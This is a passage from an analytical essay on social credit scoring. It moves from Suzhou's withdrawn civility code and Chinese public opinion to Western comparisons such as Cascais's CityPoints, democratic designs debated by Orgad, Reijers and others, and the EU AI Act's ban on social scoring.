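The second scheme was the Civilization Code of September 2020, also translated as the civility code. Suzhou built it into the app that residents already used for Covid health codes. Users started with 1,000 points, lost points for traffic offences and could gain them by volunteering. Officials planned to add indexes for recycling, dining and online behaviour. According to Global Voices' *A Chinese city withdraws ‘civility code’ following online criticism* (2020), the city's police said that high scorers would have advantages in finding jobs, enrolling in schools and using public services.

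Scores on the traffic index were to reset every year, according to an article translated in China Digital Times' *Suzhou "Civility Code"*. This only partly fits the theory. Reijers feared in 2019 that a bad score would follow people for life, which the yearly reset would have prevented, but drivers would still have had to earn a good score again each year.

Criticism spread quickly on Chinese social media. The sociologist Yu Jianrong asked who had the authority to set and measure standards of civility, and who had the right to deprive citizens of equal access to public services in the name of civility. Yu, who would have had to live with such schemes, was raising the objection about rights and ends. Others compared the code to the "good citizen" certificates that the Japanese army issued in occupied China. Even the state-run China Daily opposed the code. Its editorial *Vanity app goes against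 modern governance* (2020) appealed to the rule of law and called it ridiculous to try to convey a person's moral integrity through an app.

Officials ended the trial on 6 September, after 5,861 people had signed up, and said they would revise the code. Cang (2020) reports in *Suzhou to modify its civility program* that the city said registration was voluntary and losing points would have no consequences. The lawyer Ding Jinkun, who thought the scores discriminatory, asked in Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on ‘Civility Code’ for Monitoring Residents* what the point was in that case. Many residents doubted that registration was really voluntary. The city's app was also supposed to be optional, but one parent quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system, but it was too Orwellian* (2020) had to show a code from it to collect children from kindergarten.

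The retreat counts against the idea that social credit must keep expanding once the technology exists. People with few political freedoms stopped the code by criticising it in public, which is close to what Arendt meant by political action. Similarly, *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from MERICS, a German institute for research on China, found that pilot projects using points to steer people beyond what the law requires had ended or become voluntary. But the code lasted only three days, so it is weak evidence of how years of scoring would affect people's willingness to protest. Residents could also object only because they noticed it. The less conspicuous Fragrans Score caused no comparable outcry, and Reijers and colleagues still described it as operating in 2022.

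### Digital bureaucracy

In the 2019 debate, Jiahong Chen predicts a "digital bureaucracy" rather than a dictatorship. Officials would use scores because they are convenient. A council short of social housing, for instance, might give priority to applicants with high scores because that is easier than assessing each family's needs. The official couldn't make an exception, and responsibility would be spread so widely that nobody would have to answer for the result. Chen thinks people would suffer more from indifference than from suppression.

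The mechanism is function creep, in which a scheme spreads to purposes it wasn't set up for. Chen's main example is the change from central lists of offenders to local scores for good deeds. A year later, Suzhou tried to turn a health app into a way of judging people's manners. Reijers and colleagues give another example, Hangzhou's City Brain, which began as a way of managing traffic and now covers nearly every aspect of running the city. During the pandemic, officials found further uses for social credit. In Shandong, people could lose credit for refusing to wear a mask or joining a crowded gathering. Chen warns that democracies face the same temptation, because their officials can also add a legitimate goal to an existing scheme without public debate.

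The Meritown study supports Chen's account of how schemes grow. Meritown's 389 scoring rules changed with official priorities, according to SCCEI. Officials created more rewards for volunteering during a campaign for civic engagement. In the pandemic, they quickly added a 10-point deduction for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control.

But the same rules count against Chen's milder forecast. They list 71 severe offences that immediately lower a resident's grade. A quarter of these are political, the largest group. Two-thirds of the political offences concern petitioning the local government, which is legal, though local officials often discourage it. Residents with the lowest grade face police monitoring. In Meritown, a resident who keeps petitioning about tainted food may therefore lose standing rather than merely go unrewarded.

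Meritown is an extreme case, since Liu and Rona-Tas chose it as a national model that tracks more kinds of behaviour than any other city scheme in China. Still, it suggests that a scheme can be both bureaucratic and repressive. Once officials have a list of scored conduct, adding an item takes little effort, and they find complaints a nuisance. Function creep thus supplies a reason, missing from Reijers's argument, why a scheme might drift towards suppressing politics even if nobody designed it to. How far it drifts probably depends on whether courts, journalists or voters can get the item removed.

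### Public approval in China

Many Chinese citizens do not see social credit as a threat to their freedom. The best-known evidence is Kostka's 2019 study *China's social credit systems and public opinion*. Kostka also describes the results in MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*. Between February and April 2018, Kostka surveyed 2,209 people who were representative of internet users aged 14 to 65 by age, gender and region. Eighty per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was highest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated city dwellers.

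It isn't clear what the respondents were approving of. More than 80 per cent used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, but only 7 per cent knew that they were in a local government's pilot. Even among those who lived somewhere with a pilot, only 11 per cent knew. This low awareness is the strongest evidence against the claim that people labour for their scores, at least as a description of China in 2018. The survey also can't show how people feel about being scored as citizens, since hardly any respondents had knowingly experienced it.

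People in authoritarian states may also hesitate to criticise the government to a pollster. Kostka accepts that this could explain some of the approval, but notes that in-depth interviews gave similar results. The interviews are not much of a check, because someone wary of a questionnaire has at least as much reason to be wary of an interviewer. Still, there are plausible reasons for real support. In Kostka's survey, 76 per cent saw a general lack of trust in Chinese society as a problem. Steinhardt and Göbel (2026), in *Protecting society from itself*, found that the state has had some success on social media in presenting deeper intrusion as protection against a society without norms.

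Public approval would not refute Reijers. On the republican view, a slave with a kind master is still a slave, and a contented citizen may still depend on the goodwill of whoever writes the catalogue. But it matters whether people know what they are accepting. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System* summarises a 2019 experiment in which Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested how such knowledge affects support among 750 students at three elite Chinese universities. Some students read about social credit punishing a drunk driver, some about it punishing a critic of the government, some about both and some about neither. Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repressive use lowered support by 12 per cent, while learning about the drunk driver did not raise it.

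The researchers also found signs that scoring could affect equality among citizens. In a nationwide online survey of 2,028 people, 62 per cent said they would see a friend with a low score differently or hesitate to think well of them. Few respondents would have learned from the official press that a friend might lose points for protesting, although at least ten local governments had such rules. The researchers read 646 reports on social credit from the three main state media outlets and found one sentence about possible political repression.

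## How China's system differs from Western scoring, and whether a democracy could have one

Democracies also score people. In *Social Credit Systems*, the essay that closed the 2019 debate, Orgad surveyed how they do it and asked whether a liberal-democratic version of social credit was possible.

Most of his examples come from business. Landlords check blacklists of tenants, shops refuse returns from customers who have sent back too much, and insurers offer better terms to people who share data from a fitness tracker or a device in their car. The best known is the credit score, such as FICO's in the United States, which rates how likely someone is to repay a loan. It draws on their payment history, debts and length of credit history, among other things.

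The state examples are fewer but closer to social credit. Everyone who serves in the Israeli army gets a quality score between 41 and 56, which reportedly reflects education, motivation, a psychometric test and an interview. The score influences which post a soldier gets, which can affect how well they do in later life. At Ben Gurion Airport, the authorities give every passenger a security-risk score and keep blacklists and redlists.

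Orgad's closest match to a Chinese city scheme is CityPoints, an app in Cascais, a municipality near Lisbon. People earned points for good deeds and exchanged them for vouchers. They could earn points by, for example, recycling, using public transport, volunteering, adopting an animal or taking part in the municipality's participatory budget, according to Cascais Municipal Council's presentation of the app, *City Points Cascais*. Under the council's rules, *Cascais Citypoints* (2022), anyone could join, even people who lived elsewhere, and points expired after a year. The council published monthly rankings, in which people could use a pseudonym, and gave extra points to the top five. Nobody could lose points for bad behaviour. The council closed the app on 31 July 2024. In a notice also called *City Points Cascais*, it reported that 12,307 people had used the app over seven years.

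### Orgad's four differences

Orgad thinks China's system differs from Western scoring in consent, scope, authority and its effect on human rights.

His point about consent is that Western ratings are mostly voluntary, since nobody has to use Uber or apply for a credit card, whereas China planned to make its system mandatory in 2020. His own examples weaken this claim. Israeli conscripts can't decline the army's score, and a traveller can avoid the airport's only by not flying. Nobody has to borrow, but insurers also use credit scores, and firms such as Experian sell employment and credit checks. The score depends partly on the length of someone's credit history, so a person who has never borrowed has little history to be scored on. De Filippi saw a similar problem in China, where officials might take someone's wish to keep their data private as a sign of bad citizenship. CityPoints was clearly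 voluntary, since people who stayed out lost only the chance of some vouchers.

Orgad agrees with Reijers that Western systems usually rate people in limited roles, while China's rates them as citizens. Lagioia and Sartor suggest this matters because people can keep a bad rating in one role separate from their sense of who they are. Orgad writes that an American with a low credit score may not get a loan but can still take a fast train or send a child to the same school. That seems right about the direct effects, but the indirect ones are harder to contain, because someone whom landlords turn away may end up in a district with worse schools.

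CityPoints falls on the Chinese side of this distinction. The council set out to reward people for their citizenship, and it counted deeds as different as recycling and adopting an animal. But the points worked more like a currency than a rating, since a volunteer who spent them on an event ticket had fewer left but was not judged a worse citizen. Only the monthly rankings compared people with one another.

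Authority concerns who holds the data and acts on it. Orgad expected China to combine government records with those of firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, as if the US government shared a database with Facebook, Google and Amazon. This overstated the contrast, since the national platform mainly pools official records and Sesame Credit had no link to it. The separation between government and company data in the West is also less secure than it looks. Joshua Fairfield, a law professor at Washington and Lee University, argues in the same debate that Western companies keep their data apart more to guard against competitors than to protect privacy. He adds that the American and British governments have avoided constitutional limits on mass surveillance by leaving the collection to private firms.

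Orgad argues that Chinese penalties raise a human rights problem because they can affect education, housing and freedom of movement. By contrast, someone with a low Uber score loses a ride, to which they have no right and for which there are alternatives. Vouchers for books and events don't raise this problem, though Orgad also mentions cheaper municipal housing among the rewards that cities may offer. He concedes that a bad credit score or a high-risk label at an airport can also infringe basic rights. He adds that people in the West, unlike people in China, can challenge a score in court and vote on the future of the system.

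### How the joint article changed the list

In the abstract of their 2020 draft, Orgad and Reijers list four criteria: scope, authority, regulation and regime. They no longer list consent or human rights, though the courts and elections that Orgad had mentioned under human rights now seem to have their own headings. The introduction to the published article, which Backer reprinted in *Liberal Democratic Engagement With Chinese Social Credit*, also drops regulation, leaving three criteria: whether a system is all-encompassing or limited to one field, whether it is centralised and public or decentralised and private, and whether it is part of a democratic regime.

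Consent was the weakest of the four criteria, so the list is better without it. But without human rights, nothing on the list measures how badly a score can hurt someone. Regime type is also of little use for the article's purpose, because Orgad and Reijers warn in the published abstract of similar patterns "mushrooming in liberal democracies", where every scheme passes the regime test.

The Netherlands shows that the test guarantees little. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Dutch authorities' use of automated risk profiling in administering childcare benefits contributed to disproportionate measures against families. Legal review did have some effect, since another Dutch risk-scoring system, SyRI, was later found to be unlawful.

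### Degree or principle

Orgad concludes that the case against social credit is "not a matter of principle, but degree". He objects to the design, application and consequences of such systems, and thinks the challenge for political theorists is to design a democratic one. Reijers's argument of the same year applies to any state that scores its citizens, including a democratic one.

Reijers accepts that narrower schemes do less harm, but for him a scheme improves as it becomes less of a social credit system. Orgad thinks a scheme could remain a social credit system and still be acceptable if people had a say in it, could appeal, and did not risk their basic rights. CityPoints comes close to what Orgad wanted. Reijers would presumably find it fairly harmless but still object that it teaches people to volunteer for vouchers.

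The joint article contains both views. In the draft abstract, Orgad and Reijers write that China's system is, "paradoxically", "not fundamentally different" from Western credit systems, which sounds like Orgad's view. They also claim that it redefines the essence of citizenship, which sounds like Reijers's. Both claims can be true only if Western scoring is changing citizenship too, which may be why they end with a warning to the West. The published abstract omits the first claim, and in the introduction they write that the new forms of governance rest on "fundamentally different conceptions of freedom". On the question of principle, the article seems to have moved towards Reijers's view, though its criteria of scope and centralisation still allow for differences of degree. In the introduction, they promise standards for telling systems apart, but not the democratic design Orgad had asked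 for.

### Van 't Klooster's case for a democratic system

Jens van 't Klooster, then a fellow in political science at the European University Institute, had already sketched a social credit system for a democracy. He begins by arguing that markets, which decide much of what people get in Western societies, reward virtue badly. Markets too "make" citizens, by rewarding skill at anticipating prices. People who work diligently all their lives seldom earn the most, and what people have often depends more on what their parents did than on what they did themselves.

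Philosophers have long known this, and most have responded by lowering the standard for markets. John Rawls on the left and Friedrich Hayek on the right agree that markets need not reward virtue if their outcomes can be justified in another way. For Rawls, inequalities are just if they benefit the worst-off most. Van 't Klooster thinks it unfair to excuse markets from a moral test and then reject social credit for failing the same test.

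He goes further and argues that a well-designed system could make capitalist societies more just. Citizens could decide together which behaviour to reward, and the rating could cover anything they could reliably measure. Suppose someone gives up work for ten years to look after a disabled parent. They earn nothing for this in the market, and employers may later hold the gap against them. Voters could decide that such care matters, and a rating could then move the carer up the queue for a flat. The rewards could be proportionate to the good done. Romele also suggests giving more credit to people from disadvantaged backgrounds, though he sees no sign of this in China.

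Van 't Klooster doesn't defend everything that China calls social credit. He regards banning someone from flying for entering a cockpit as ordinary punishment. He also accepts that the lack of appeals, the surveillance and the opaque rules are serious problems, but he blames them on the surrounding political institutions rather than on social credit itself.

It is a good argument against comparing social credit with an ideal society. But the design has conflicting aims, because van 't Klooster wants the rating both to reward people in proportion to their virtue and to predict how they will behave. A fair reward should ignore who someone's parents are, but a prediction may be more accurate if it takes them into account. A predictive rating could therefore bring back the inherited advantage he dislikes in markets. De Filippi adds that people could accumulate social credit much as they accumulate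 capital. Sesame Credit raised the scores of people who associated with high scorers, which gave high scorers a reason to mix only with each other.

### Whether a state can do what a market does

Cristie Ford, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, rejects the comparison with markets. People use markets to exchange things, not to decide who morally deserves what. Markets are also decentralised, and no one has yet gained control of them. Someone turned down by one bank can try another, but has no alternative to the state if it rates them badly. Ford's more damaging point, it seems to me, is that China has markets and inherited wealth too, so social credit has little chance of replacing them.

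 The carer would still compete for flats with people who can simply buy one, and who can also afford the time to volunteer.

In *Liberal Democratic Engagement With Chinese Social Credit*, a response to the 2021 article, Larry Catá Backer argues that all societies try to perfect their members. Liberal states once left this task to religious authorities and now leave it largely to the private sphere, which lets them claim to stay out of it while nudging markets towards the results they want. China's Communist Party openly treats the task as its duty. On this view, the difference in authority that Orgad and Reijers stress is partly a difference of style. But delegation still matters to someone with a bad score, who can try another firm as long as the firms compete and don't share their lists.

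Ford also imagines a social credit system that respects human rights and the rule of law. It would not penalise a woman for divorcing a violent husband, or homeless people for sleeping under bridges, and anyone with a low score could get reasons and a fair appeal. Ford doubts that such a system would ever exist, because a state that lets people decide for themselves what makes a good life "is not the kind of state that dreams up SCS". Cascais is a counterexample, since Portugal is an open state. But the council's scheme had no penalties and offered only modest rewards, so Ford's claim still stands in a weaker form, that open states have little interest in schemes with serious consequences.

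### Who decides what counts

Costica Dumbrava doubts that voters could agree on a catalogue, because there are about as many ideas of good citizenship as citizens. Officials could include only what nearly everyone accepts, as CityPoints did, but that would make the algorithm "rather toothless". Otherwise, they could favour some people's views over others'.

Disagreement alone can't rule out a scheme, since democracies often favour contested values, for instance by giving tax relief on charitable donations. Disagreement is a bigger problem when a scheme combines all deeds into one total, because someone then has to decide how much recycling is worth an evening with a lonely neighbour, and people who disagree have to live with the answer. Dumbrava also argues that a state should not penalise people for binge drinking or failing to help a neighbour unless explicit laws forbid it. A scheme that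 only gives rewards avoids this objection, unless the rewards are scarce.

Mirjam Müller, a philosopher then at the Free University of Berlin, takes up van 't Klooster's hope that a rating could value work that markets ignore. Women do much of this work, and one Chinese scheme reportedly gives points for buying nappies. But in a society that expects women to look after children, Müller argues, points for childcare may make the work more visible and still leave women to do it. If only the dominant groups have a say in writing the catalogue, it will probably reflect what they already value.

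The Cascais scheme supports Müller's argument. The deputy mayor approved the deeds, the rewards and their point values, and the rules did not provide for a public vote on them, although the municipality let residents take part in its budgeting. The council's examples of rewarded deeds include adopting an animal and buying local products, but not looking after a relative. In 2019, Jiahong Chen had used buying local products as an example of how a democratic government might use civic points to pursue an unrelated policy goal.

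### The European Union's ban

Mathias Siems, of the European University Institute, and Daithí Mac Síthigh, of Queen's University Belfast, think that whether a rating system leads to a digital republic or a digital dictatorship depends on regulation. They treat China as a "normal" country experimenting with ratings, as others are. China borrowed from Western credit scoring, and Western lenders already go beyond financial records. Tala, an American firm that lends in Africa and Asia, claims to use up to 10,000 data points, including how people use their phones. Siems and Mac Síthigh thought a single "law on ratings" unlikely, and expected a combination of privacy, discrimination, consumer and competition law to regulate ratings instead.

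The European Union's AI Act has since banned some AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Article 5 prohibits these systems if the resulting score leads to people being treated unfavourably in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour. The ban covers companies as well as governments.

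The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of prohibited scoring, summarised by the Future of Privacy Forum. A job centre may not use AI to score unemployed people on unrelated data such as their health or marital status, and an insurer may not price life insurance from a customer's bank spending. Most of Orgad's commercial examples remain lawful, including credit scores that use relevant financial data, insurance that depends on how someone drives, and passengers' ratings of drivers. But a score that is lawful for a loan decision may be unlawful in another context. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

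Other laws impose many of the limits on scoring, as Siems and Mac Síthigh expected. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score. In a later Austrian case, the court held that people are entitled to meaningful information about how a firm arrived at their score. EU consumer credit law also bars lenders from taking data from social networks, which the Singapore-based lender Lenddo has used to assess borrowers.

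The ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025, and the provisions for enforcing it since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action over social scoring. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in industries including telemarketing. Companies that break Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives these figures for the article's newest ban, on sexual deepfakes, and the same maximum applies to social scoring.

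Orgad wrote before the Act existed, but his four differences are a useful way to read it. The Act keeps scope almost unchanged, as the rule about unrelated contexts. It replaces his concern for fundamental rights with a lower threshold, since even minor harm can be disproportionate to what someone did. It doesn't make consent a condition, so a scheme can be banned even if people signed up for it. The ban applies whether a government or a company runs the scheme. Because the law binds democracies, it implies that elections and courts alone don't make scoring safe.

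CityPoints closed six months before the ban took effect, and it would probably have been lawful anyway. The council did evaluate social behaviour over time, and the guidelines count volunteering as social behaviour. But the ban applies only to AI systems, and adding up points doesn't require AI. Microsoft's *Portuguese destination city Cascais promotes civic value with cloud-based engagement platform* says the software included a machine-learning service, but that doesn't show that AI produced the scores. It is also hard to see how missing a voucher was unfair treatment. A city that used AI to score residents and gave high scorers priority for housing might break the ban, because the guidelines say such preferential treatment may be covered.

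EU law is generally closer to Orgad's position than to Reijers's. It does not forbid a city to rate people as citizens, only to treat them unfairly as a result, and it does not address whether the rating makes them conformist. It is harder to reconcile with van 't Klooster's position. A rating that used AI to combine many kinds of behaviour and helped decide who gets homes, jobs and loans would carry data from one part of life into others. The ban is meant to prevent this, even if citizens had voted for the rating.
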